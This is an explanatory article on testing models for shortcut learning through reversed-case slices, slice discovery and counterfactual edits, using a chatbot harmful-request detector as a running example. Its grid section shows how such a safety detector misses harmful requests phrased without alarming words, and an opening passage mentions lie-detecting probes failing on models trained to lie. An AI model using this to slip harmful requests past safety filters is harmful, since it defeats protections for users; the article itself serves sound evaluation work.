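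Most of this evidence comes from small models and short sentences. Poulis and colleagues used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues tested only explicit markers such as "not", not words such as "unhappy" and "seldom". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested lie detectors, including activation probes, on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had led the model to lie, but the probes did much worse on models trained to lie. These tests weren't about negation, but they suggest that increasing model size alone won't make probes reliable in new conditions. Probes also require access to activations, which the developers of commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 don't normally give to outsiders, so these studies can't show whether those models make negation errors because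 the concept is missing or because it is overridden.

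## Choosing and building held-out slices

An evaluator doesn't need a model's activations to test it on reversed cases. But ordinary test sets contain few of these or none, so the evaluator usually has to add them, in five steps:

1. List the cues that could stand in for the concept.
2. Cross each cue with the right answer, as in the Waterbirds grid.
3. Deliberately fill the cells where the cue and the answer disagree.
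4. Keep those examples out of training and tuning.
5. Report the score for every cell as well as the average.

A detector might be built to flag chatbot requests that seek help with causing harm, such as hurting or defrauding someone. The most obvious cue it could learn in place of that concept is alarming vocabulary, such as "kill" or "poison". Other possible cues are a hostile tone, a subject such as chemistry, or the language of the request. The way the training data were collected often suggests more. If the developers found their harmful examples by searching for alarming words, those words are almost certainly a cue. They can quickly check a suspected cue with a classifier that sees only that cue. The better this classifier does on the ordinary test, the less that test can show about whether the detector has learned the concept.

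### Filling and reading the grid

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 requests, and the detector relies mostly on alarming words. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Common case: "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" 350 of 360 right. | Reversed case: "Write a text from my grandmother's bank asking for her PIN." 4 of 40 right. |
| **Harmless** | Reversed case: "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" 90 of 300 right. | Common case: "How long should I boil an egg?" 9,280 of 9,300 right. |

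The overall accuracy of 97.2% hides the problem. Developers of such detectors would usually separate harmful from harmless requests, but that doesn't reveal it either, since the detector catches 88.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 2.4% of harmless ones. Splitting by the cue alone can be even more misleading. Accuracy on requests without alarming words is 99.4%, even though the detector misses 90% of the harmful ones among them. Both failures are visible only when requests are split by harmfulness and alarming words together.

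A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about four harmful ones without alarming words, so the evaluator has to search for more or write them. Someone also has to check the labels in the small cells by hand. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of the 9,300 ordinary harmless requests as harmful, they would add 93 mistakes to a cell with 40 genuine examples, and the score for that cell would mostly measure labelling errors.

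Three yes-or-no cues crossed with the answer give a grid of 16 cells, and ten give 2,048. A reasonable compromise is to make one grid for each cue and add a slice in which all the cues point to the wrong answer. The extra slice is needed because training against one cue can make a network rely more on another, as happened in the UrbanCars results. The evaluator should also vary the other features within each cell. If every harmless request with alarming words is about programming, a detector could pass by treating programming questions as safe.

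### Which subgroups to cross

Evaluators often split results by recorded attributes, such as age or sex. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, show how this can go wrong when developers use the same groups to correct a model. They prepared four datasets (digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments) in which a cue matched the answer in 87.5% of the training examples. Each dataset also had a second attribute unrelated to the answer. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the cue was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. The cue matched the answer in 95% of examples from one group and 80% from the other, but in the test data it carried no information about the answer.

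A network trained in the standard way did worse on one sex than the other in data with the original correlation, so a developer might try to fix this by balancing the training data by sex. Across the four datasets and four corrective methods, grouping by the second attribute made overall performance worse than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments. The table averages results over two of those methods, Group DRO and resampling, and both columns compare the two groups defined by the second attribute.

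| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute × answer | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Cue × answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue × answer × second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The best way to narrow the gap between the sexes was to use groups defined partly by the pacemaker. Men and women each already made up half the training data, so balancing the sexes changed nothing, and the pacemaker still matched the answer 87.5% of the time. Training only on the less affected sex would have lowered that rate to 80%, while balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and answer lowers it to 50%.

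Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference. A finer split helps only if it separates examples where the cue is right from those where it is wrong.

Alloula and colleagues varied the groups used in training but not those used in testing, so any lesson for test design is an inference, though it seems a safe one. A performance gap between two groups of people is worth reporting in itself, but it may arise from a cue that is more common in one of them. A harmful-request detector might wrongly flag nurses more often than teachers because nurses ask about overdoses. A test split by profession would show the gap, and a test that included both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words, would help to explain it.

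### Keeping the slices out of training and tuning

Reversed cases can influence a model even if it never trains on them. In the official validation set of Waterbirds, the background doesn't predict the bird, unlike in the training set. Keeping the version of a model that scores best on that validation set therefore selects against the shortcut. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided this in *CB-SLICE* (2026) by drawing a new validation set from the training data, where the correlation is intact.

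Training on other reversed cases is often the best remedy. The test slice then has to contain new ones, not light paraphrases of the training examples, because a network can memorise exceptions while still relying on the shortcut. Holding out a whole kind of reversed case is a stricter test. For example, a developer might train the detector on harmless requests with alarming words and test it on harmful requests without them. The Redwood experiments showed that learning one kind doesn't guarantee learning the other.

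A slice also stops being held out once developers change the model in response to its score on that slice. The simplest protection is to divide each slice in two at the start, use one half during development, and score the model on the other half only once, at the end.

### A broken shortcut or an unfamiliar input

A model can fail on a reversed case because the input is unfamiliar. For example, a duck in a car park has the wrong background for a waterbird, but the model may also never have seen a car park. To show that a shortcut caused the failure, the evaluator has to change the pairing of cue and answer without introducing anything unfamiliar.

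Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compares two kinds of background change. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each of the ten digits its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit in training. One test split used the same photographs but shuffled which set went with which digit. Another used photographs that were not in the training data.

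With four backgrounds per digit, a small network scored 37.5% on shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on unseen ones. Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight such networks and got 42.1% and 67.6%. The shuffled images contained no new backgrounds, so unfamiliar photographs can't explain their lower scores. The digits were also readable, since a network trained on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%. Hidayat warns that the two splits aren't directly comparable, because unseen photographs both remove the cue and introduce new scenery. The shuffled split is therefore the better evidence of a shortcut.

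The kind of error a network makes can also help show whether it relies on the background. Hidayat measured the *background-follow rate*, the share of shuffled images that a network classified as the digit associated with their background. It was near 100% when each digit had very few backgrounds. With eight per digit, a single network had an accuracy of 71.3% and a follow rate of 26.9%, while the average of eight networks had 88.4% and 16.3%. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some shuffled images must have kept a background that matched their digit. Even a network that read every digit correctly would therefore have had a follow rate above zero. Counting only the images where the background and the digit disagree would avoid this.

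Larger networks did worse on this test. With eight backgrounds per digit, two of them scored 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled images. Hidayat suggests they had enough capacity to memorise more backgrounds, although some of the difference may come from the training settings.

The harmful-request detector has only two answers, so the evaluator can't use the kind of error to tell a shortcut from confusion and needs a separate control for novelty. "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" is a useful reversed case if both "kill" and the subject appeared often in training. The control would be a set of harmless requests without alarming words, on subjects absent from training. If the detector flags the reversed cases and passes the controls, the words are the likely cause. If it flags both, unfamiliar subjects may be enough to explain the errors.

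### Test sets borrowed from elsewhere

Testing a model on an existing dataset from another source is much easier than building a held-out slice, but the shortcut may not fail there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well this approach works for models that answer a question by selecting a passage from a text. They made two rankings of five popular models and several of their own, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. One ranking was by accuracy on other question-answering datasets, and the other was by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that is close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation set into examples that a shortcut could solve and examples that it couldn't, and calculated how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

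They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The right-hand column shows how much accuracy a model trained on each dataset lost when shortcuts stopped working.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 (the paper gives both) | 15.3% |
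| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 (the paper gives both) | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD, ordinary validation set | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions gave almost no indication of which models relied on shortcuts. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set was a much better indicator, although that set came from the same source as the training data. Ranking models by NewsQA accuracy agreed well with the shortcut ranking overall but put the wrong model first. A developer who trusted it could have chosen a model with 23% more shortcut reliance than the best available.

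One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found that models trained on the other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD, and sometimes relied on them much more heavily. The cue can therefore still predict the answer in a dataset from a new source, and relying on it may even raise the score. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing shortcuts and one of the worst for training. The study is small and covers only known shortcuts, but it gives good reason to label the cue in a borrowed dataset and count the reversed cases before relying on the score.

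### Searching for cues that nobody listed

A grid of slices only tests the cues that evaluators think to list. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that few would have thought of. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal. It also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both would make sense if the model were treating a cold climate as a sign of being further north. Two mistakes don't establish this, but they suggest testing a slice of city pairs in which the colder city is further south.

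*Slice discovery* automatically looks for patterns in a model's individual mistakes. Slice Finder, an early system, searches recorded attributes, first singly and then in combinations such as "German and male". It keeps a slice if the loss there is significantly higher than on the rest of the data and the difference is large relative to the spread of the losses. It also has to control for the number of tests, because eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) applies Slice Finder to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates.

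Photographs and sentences don't come with a column for each attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, instead use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that inputs with similar content get similar lists. Domino works in three steps:

1. It places every image in an embedding space that it shares with text.
2. It groups images that are close together and also have similar true labels and similar predictions, so that a group tends to contain one kind of mistake.
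3. It looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's and offers it as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems to test Domino, their method for finding slices where a model performs poorly. Each problem had a known weak slice. Some of these slices were rare kinds of input, some had noisy labels, and some broke a correlation, as reversed cases do. Domino found only 36% of them, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

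Newer methods often describe the inputs before looking for errors. *HiBug2* (2025) has a vision-language model write tags for each image, then searches for combinations of tags that go with mistakes. This is close to Slice Finder, except that a model supplies the missing columns. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) extends the approach to object detection, where a slice may depend on how objects are arranged. It builds hypotheses about what causes errors and tests each one statistically.

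CB-SLICE uses a classifier that first predicts named features, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the answer from those features alone. It groups the classifier's mistakes by the features most responsible for them. On Waterbirds, with one version of this classifier, 78% of the ten most typical images in CB-SLICE's matching slices came from the known reversed groups, compared with 72% for Domino. The gap was much larger across the whole matching slices, where images from the known groups made up 70% of CB-SLICE's but only 17% of Domino's. Looking only at the top ten images would therefore have made the two methods seem about equally good.

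However, CB-SLICE's feature labels included the background, so it could connect errors to a cue that was already labeled, which is much easier than discovering an unlabeled one. It also found, less expectedly, that the model misclassified some landbirds on water because it had wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't decide the answer.

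A person can also guide the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues had an algorithm pick uncertain examples from a dataset of toxic comments, then looked up whether each belonged to a given slice, in place of asking a human annotator. For one slice, 250 labels out of 12,504 were enough to recognise members with 85.8% accuracy. Slices about identities, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices defined by readers' reactions, probably because they have more distinctive words. For the harmful-request detector, this suggests that "harmless requests containing 'kill'" would be easier to collect than "harmful requests that sound friendly". People had already defined these slices, so the experiment measured how few labels an algorithm needs to fill in a known slice, not whether it can discover a new one.

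### Whether discovered slices are real

A set of mistakes can seem to share a pattern when it doesn't. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students. Each student saw groups of 20 images and described where an object detector was failing. The groups came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the detector's mistakes. The researchers then collected more images that fit each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that kind of object.

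The descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions would have led a developer to work on a problem that was small or didn't exist.

Neat-looking slices were no more reliable. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. If a detector finds most trains in snow but misses a few, a tool can group the misses together and falsely suggest that the detector struggles with snow. The students also often disagreed, and all three who looked at the same slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of slices.

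A discovered slice is a hypothesis, which the evaluator should test on examples that weren't used to find it. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces such a check, called JANUS, and applies it to Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS starts with a fixed list of properties, such as "the question is long", and compares error rates on examples with and without each one. It then shuffles the property labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that stand out must also show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on a separate half of the data.

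On 160 questions, some built to need a longer chain of lookups, JANUS confirmed that the model failed more often on the long chains (65.0% against 7.5%). It confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks. On one of these, a set of questions about long texts, the model was wrong on 51% of the sample, and a slice-search tool found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. However, searching a small sample can produce extreme groups. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in the half used for discovery but only a 5-point difference in the other half.

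A null result was also weak evidence, because the samples had at most 160 questions, and in simulations of that size the check rarely detected a true difference of 5 to 15 points. The shuffled labels had no clear advantage over standard statistical corrections, which reported fewer false patterns in simulations with no real pattern. The separate half of the data seems more valuable than the shuffled labels, since it greatly reduced false reports for both methods.

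### When the test set has no reversed cases

Slice discovery looks for patterns in a model's mistakes, so it can't find a shortcut that hasn't caused any. With the star and moon pictures, for example, a clustering algorithm would have had almost no errors to cluster, however good its embedding. OODSelect has the same limit, since it too can only choose among examples someone has already collected.

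The usual way of evaluating slice discovery tools can miss subgroups that reverse a concept's signal. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), researchers normally find slices in validation data and then score them on test data. This guards against patterns that arise by chance. But Eyuboglu and colleagues define the task on the assumption that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. If that distribution contains no reversed cases, neither the validation data nor the test data can reveal how a model handles them.

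An evaluator can create this gap without noticing. Suppose someone collects harmful requests for the detector's test by searching chat logs for alarming words. The test then contains no harmful requests without such words, so it can't show whether the detector misses them, and every discovery tool finds only false alarms on harmless requests. The grid would show this omission as an empty cell, but it can't show omissions for cues that nobody has listed.

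More unlabelled or randomly sampled data helps only if it contains reversed cases. Otherwise, new inputs have to be generated. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does this for language models by starting from existing benchmarks, writing new questions and clustering the ones that a model gets wrong. Models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.86. The paper takes this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the algorithm may simply produce more clusters when it has more errors to divide. Generated questions can also inherit cues from the original benchmark. If every harmful request in the benchmark contains an alarming word, a generator that imitates it will probably keep using such words unless told not to.

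## Writing and checking counterfactual inputs

Editing existing inputs one at a time gives an evaluator more control than generating new questions, because the rest of each input stays the same. Counterfactual pairs made this way exposed the failures on negated questions and altered riddles. But a pair is useful only if the edit has the intended effect on the correct answer, and many edits don't.

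### Three kinds of edit

A harmful-request detector should flag "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" An evaluator can edit this request in three ways:

- An *answer-preserving* edit leaves the right answer alone. If "neighbour's" becomes "landlord's", the detector should still flag the request.
- An *answer-reversing* edit changes the right answer to its opposite. "How do I stop someone poisoning my neighbour's dog?" is harmless.
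- A *directional* edit moves the right answer in a known direction by an unknown amount. Adding "without anyone finding out" should not lower the detector's estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful.

Suppose the detector flags all requests that contain an alarming word, and only those. It passes the landlord test, and would pass thousands like it, because the edited request still contains "poison". It fails the answer-reversing test for the same reason. Even a detector that flagged nothing would pass every answer-preserving test, because these tests check only whether the output stays the same, not whether it is correct.

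How the alarming-word detector does on an edit depends on whether the edit touches the cue:

| | Alarming word stays | Alarming word goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer should stay the same** | "my neighbour's dog" becomes "my landlord's dog". The detector passes. | "kill a frozen Python process" becomes "stop a frozen Python process". The detector fails. |
| **Answer should reverse** | "poison my neighbour's dog" becomes "stop someone poisoning my neighbour's dog". The detector fails. | "poison my neighbour's dog" becomes "feed my neighbour's dog". The detector passes. |

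An edit reveals a shortcut only if it changes either the cue or the answer, but not both. Replacing "poison" with "feed" changes both, so it turns one common case into another.

### CheckList and contrast sets

Software engineers sometimes test a program without knowing the correct output, by changing its input and checking how the output changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests use edits that should leave the output unchanged, and its directional expectation tests use edits that should change it in a known way, sometimes to a specific new answer. Neither needs labelled data, unlike CheckList's minimum functionality tests, which are simple labelled examples, often generated from templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}."

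Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on tweets about airlines. Changing a place name should not affect the sentiment, but it changed the Google model's prediction 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." made Google's model rate the tweet noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's. On labelled sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three models failed at least 90% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the same tests work on any model whose outputs an evaluator can see.

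*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on edits that change the right answer. A *contrast set* is a group of small edits to one test input, written by experts. For example, in a dataset that asks whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, the experts changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs". Small edits keep whatever cues the original contained, so a model that relies on those cues will repeat its old answer.

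Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write the edits, working from a list of the phenomena they want to test. The authors should not watch a model's answers as they write, because that would bias the set towards that model's quirks. On most datasets each edit took one to three minutes on average, so 1,000 edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

### Counting complete pairs

Pair consistency gives credit only when a model answers both members of a pair correctly. Suppose a test has 100 answer-reversing pairs and two possible answers:

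| Model | Originals right | Edited inputs right | All items right | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the original answers and ignores every edit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Applies the concept to half the pairs and ignores the edit in the rest | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

A model that ignores the edit gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one member of each pair right, whether or not its answer to the original is correct. If a model gets a fraction *a* of the items right, its pair consistency (the share of pairs with both members right) can be anywhere between 2*a* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and *a*. A model that scores 80% on the items could therefore get anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs fully right.

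Answer-preserving pairs need a separate score. A model that answers every original input correctly and never changes its answer after an edit gets all of these pairs right, so it would score 90% on pair consistency in a test with 90 answer-preserving pairs and 10 answer-reversing ones.

Gardner and colleagues call their version of the measure contrast consistency. A model gets credit only if it is right on the original and every edit. For four of their ten datasets, researchers who hadn't written the edits also answered a sample of the items. The table gives percentages, but the exact measure varies by dataset.

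| Dataset | Model, originals | Model, edits | Model, complete sets | People, originals | People, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

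People did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so harder items can't explain the model's drop there. On Quoref, people's scores fell nearly seven points, so part of the model's 15-point drop may come from edited items that are harder or faulty.

Another of the ten datasets tested a program that parses sentences. The words after "with" describe the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs, whereas guessing between the two readings would have gotten both right in 25%. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser had a fixed preference for each group of words and almost never considered what followed "with".

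Failing a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the concept, but passing one is much weaker evidence that it has, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Edits that leave the answer where it was

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the CheckList paper), asked six language models to write counterfactual clinical cases, starting from 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. After a model answered a question, they picked a different listed option as the target. The model then had to rewrite the case with the smallest realistic change that would make the target correct, and answer the rewritten case. An attempt was valid if the new answer was the target and the change was plausible and limited in scope.

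Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model made a plausible change but its answer didn't change to the target. In another 175, the change was too large. In 104, the model stated the target answer without changing the clinical facts, and the remaining 8 had formatting errors.

In one valid case, the model changed a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which raised the required dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units to 3,000. In a failed case, the question was which finding was most specific to a young man's inflamed bowel condition. The model changed him to a young woman, which did not change the answer. An automated judge gave this edit five out of five for plausibility.

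Models that answered the original questions accurately did not always write valid edits. MedGemma 27B did best on both, with 87.1% accuracy and 63.3% validity. A DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, but only 10.0% of its edits were valid.

The 25.3% figure does not show how many edits a doctor would have rejected. Each model answered its own edited case, so an unchanged answer could mean the edit was bad or the model misjudged a good one. The target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and a small change may not always have been enough to reach it. No clinician checked any of the cases, and GPT-4o mini made most of the plausibility judgements. The study is still a useful warning that an edited case can be fluent and realistic without changing the right answer.

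### What an invalid pair does to the score

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 edits meant to reverse the right answer, but 20 of them leave it unchanged, and the answer key lists a reversed answer for all 100. In those 20 pairs, a perfect model gives the same answer to the original and edited inputs, so one of its two answers is marked wrong. Its pair consistency is then 80%, and its apparent errors look the same as those of a model that ignores the edits. If only a quarter of the pairs were valid, a perfect model would score 25%.

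Invalid answer-preserving pairs can make a bad model score higher than a good one. If an edit accidentally changes the right answer, a model that correctly changes its prediction is penalized for inconsistency, while a model whose prediction stays the same gets full credit.

The safest check is to have someone who didn't write the edit answer both members of the pair without seeing the intended answers. This person should know the subject well enough to answer, so clinical cases need a clinician. They should also confirm that the cue is present or absent as planned and that nothing else relevant has changed. A second person should repeat the work on at least a sample, so that the evaluator can report how often the two agree. The evaluator should discard faulty pairs before running any model. Discarding them afterwards can bias the score, because people look harder for faults in pairs that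 a favoured model got wrong.

If a test is too large for people to check every pair by hand, they can check the automatic checker instead. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) did this for 128 edits used to test models that answer questions about images. The automatic check matched one annotator's judgments on 89.8% of edits and the other's on 95.3%. The annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%, so the automatic check was about as reliable as a person, but some edits were hard even for people to judge.

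### Who should write the edits

It is easier to trust a language model to write edits when the task is narrow and something else checks the result. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove a suspected cue from a sentence pair while keeping the relationship between the sentences. A short script checked that the cue was gone, and a different language model checked the meaning. If either check failed, GPT-4o got feedback and tried again.

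Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten surface patterns in the language inference dataset MultiNLI and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. A correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

Those edits were answer-preserving. Gardner and colleagues argue that answer-reversing edits are much harder to automate, because a program usually has to be able to do the task to identify which changes would alter the answer. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made the job easier by specifying the faults in advance. A language model first extracted a research paper's results, conclusions and findings, then broke a link between them, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. A language model judge then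 checked that each edit met requirements such as damaging the paper's soundness while changing little else. If the judge rejected an edited paper, the system tried again with a different finding. The planted faults had no significant effect on reviews written by automatic reviewing systems.

The model under test should not write its own edits. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. In a task about predicting income from age and education, 97.14% of the edits changed the prediction, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the rate fell to 36.30%. In a house-price task, OpenAI's o3 often avoided the problem by choosing the largest house available. These rates count every edit that changed the model's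 prediction, whether or not the right answer also changed. If a model can't predict its own response to an edit, it is a poor judge of whether the edit is a fair test.

### Comparing with a control edit

Even a valid edit can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the attribute being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap are not clear evidence of sensitivity to gender.

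Any edit to a text changes several things together. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the words, and models sometimes respond to small changes in wording that carry no meaning. An evaluator therefore needs a *control edit*, which alters the same input to a similar extent without touching the cue or the right answer. For the harmful-request detector, the set might be:

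- **Original:** "How do I kill a frozen Python process?"
- **Cue edit:** "How do I stop a frozen Python process?"
- **Control edit:** "How do I kill a stuck Python process?"

If the detector changes its answer on 15% of cue edits and 14% of control edits, the test provides little evidence that the detector relies on the word "kill".

A control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the counterfactual edit does. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. A heavily rewritten control could therefore hide a real effect of a one-word edit, and a lightly rewritten one could exaggerate the effect of a long edit.

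Many models answer the same input differently from run to run, so repeating the unchanged question is also useful, but it doesn't replace a control edit. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. The edit had a larger effect than random variation between runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. Across five statistical measures, only 5 of 120 comparisons with paraphrases were significant, and all 5 involved adding colourful language to text given to the smaller model.

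A method this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it with an edit that changes the correct answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more than under the control. They also tested an edit that should not change the answer, making the patient one year older and asking the same question, and found almost no effect.

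The method also detected a bias that a count of changed answers would nearly have missed. Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But making the person female consistently lowered the model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse", by about 0.5 in log-odds. The shift was usually too small to change the answer. Evaluators who can see a model's probabilities should compare those as well as its answers, although many commercial models don't provide them.

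A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the model ignores the cue. The reanalysis of medical advice used only 100 patient descriptions. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the control effect too large.

In the clinical study, Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence about race and sex to the start of each case, and 20.3% of answers changed. The sentence didn't always fit the case. One edited question began by saying that a 45-year-old white male "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The models also ran with a setting that makes their answers vary randomly. The study had no control sentence that was equally awkward but did not mention race or sex, so the 20.3% can't be read as the effect of demographics.

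### Counterfactual X-rays

Hospitals can't supply counterfactual pairs of X-rays, but image generators can approximate them. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator called RadCF in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* and used it to look for shortcuts in classifiers that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs).

The cue was the direction of the X-ray. Patients who can stand usually have the beam pass from back to front, while very ill patients often have it pass from front to back as they lie down. Xing and colleagues drew ten training sets from the same public collection, each with a stronger link between direction and effusion than the last. In the most biased set, 81.0% of back-to-front images showed effusion but only 0.6% of front-to-back images did. They then gave each classifier three versions of every test image:

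- the original;
- a counterfactual in which RadCF had changed the direction;
- a control with small changes that kept the direction, such as a mirror image or slightly different colours.

Changing the direction altered the classifier's prediction for 11% of images at the weakest bias and 47% at the strongest. The rate for the controls stayed flat. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. The test images had the same bias as the training images, so the AUC understated how much the classifiers relied on direction.

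The control images didn't go through the generator, so some predictions may have changed because of artefacts in the generated images rather than the new direction. Artefacts can't easily explain the whole result, since every classifier saw images from the same generator but the more biased ones changed their predictions more often. A better control would use images that RadCF regenerated without changing their direction.

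Validity is a bigger worry. When RadCF changed the direction, a separate classifier confirmed the new direction in 99.6% of images, but another classifier's reading of effusion matched the original label in only 72.6%. The effusion classifier makes mistakes, so RadCF may not have altered the disease in every mismatched image, but it probably did in some. Measured success also depends heavily on which classifier is used. For adding or removing effusion, RadCF's success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six other classifiers. A radiologist needs to check a sample of the pairs, just as an expert does with text.

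Xing and colleagues also corrected the classifiers by adding generated copies of the training images with the direction changed. At the strongest bias, the share of predictions that changed with direction fell from 59.3% to 11.5%, while the AUC on real images hardly changed. The 59.3% differs from the 47% above because it comes from a separate experiment. They generated the training images with one version of RadCF and the test images with another. With the same version for both, a classifier could have passed the test by learning that generator's peculiarities. The two versions are still closely related, so a test with an unrelated generator would be more convincing.

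### Fixing the model with the same edits

Counterfactuals can also reduce reliance on a shortcut without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit each input at test time to make one version for each possible value of the cue, then average the model's predictions across the versions. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a final sentence in which the user said the solution was correct, said it was incorrect, or expressed uncertainty.

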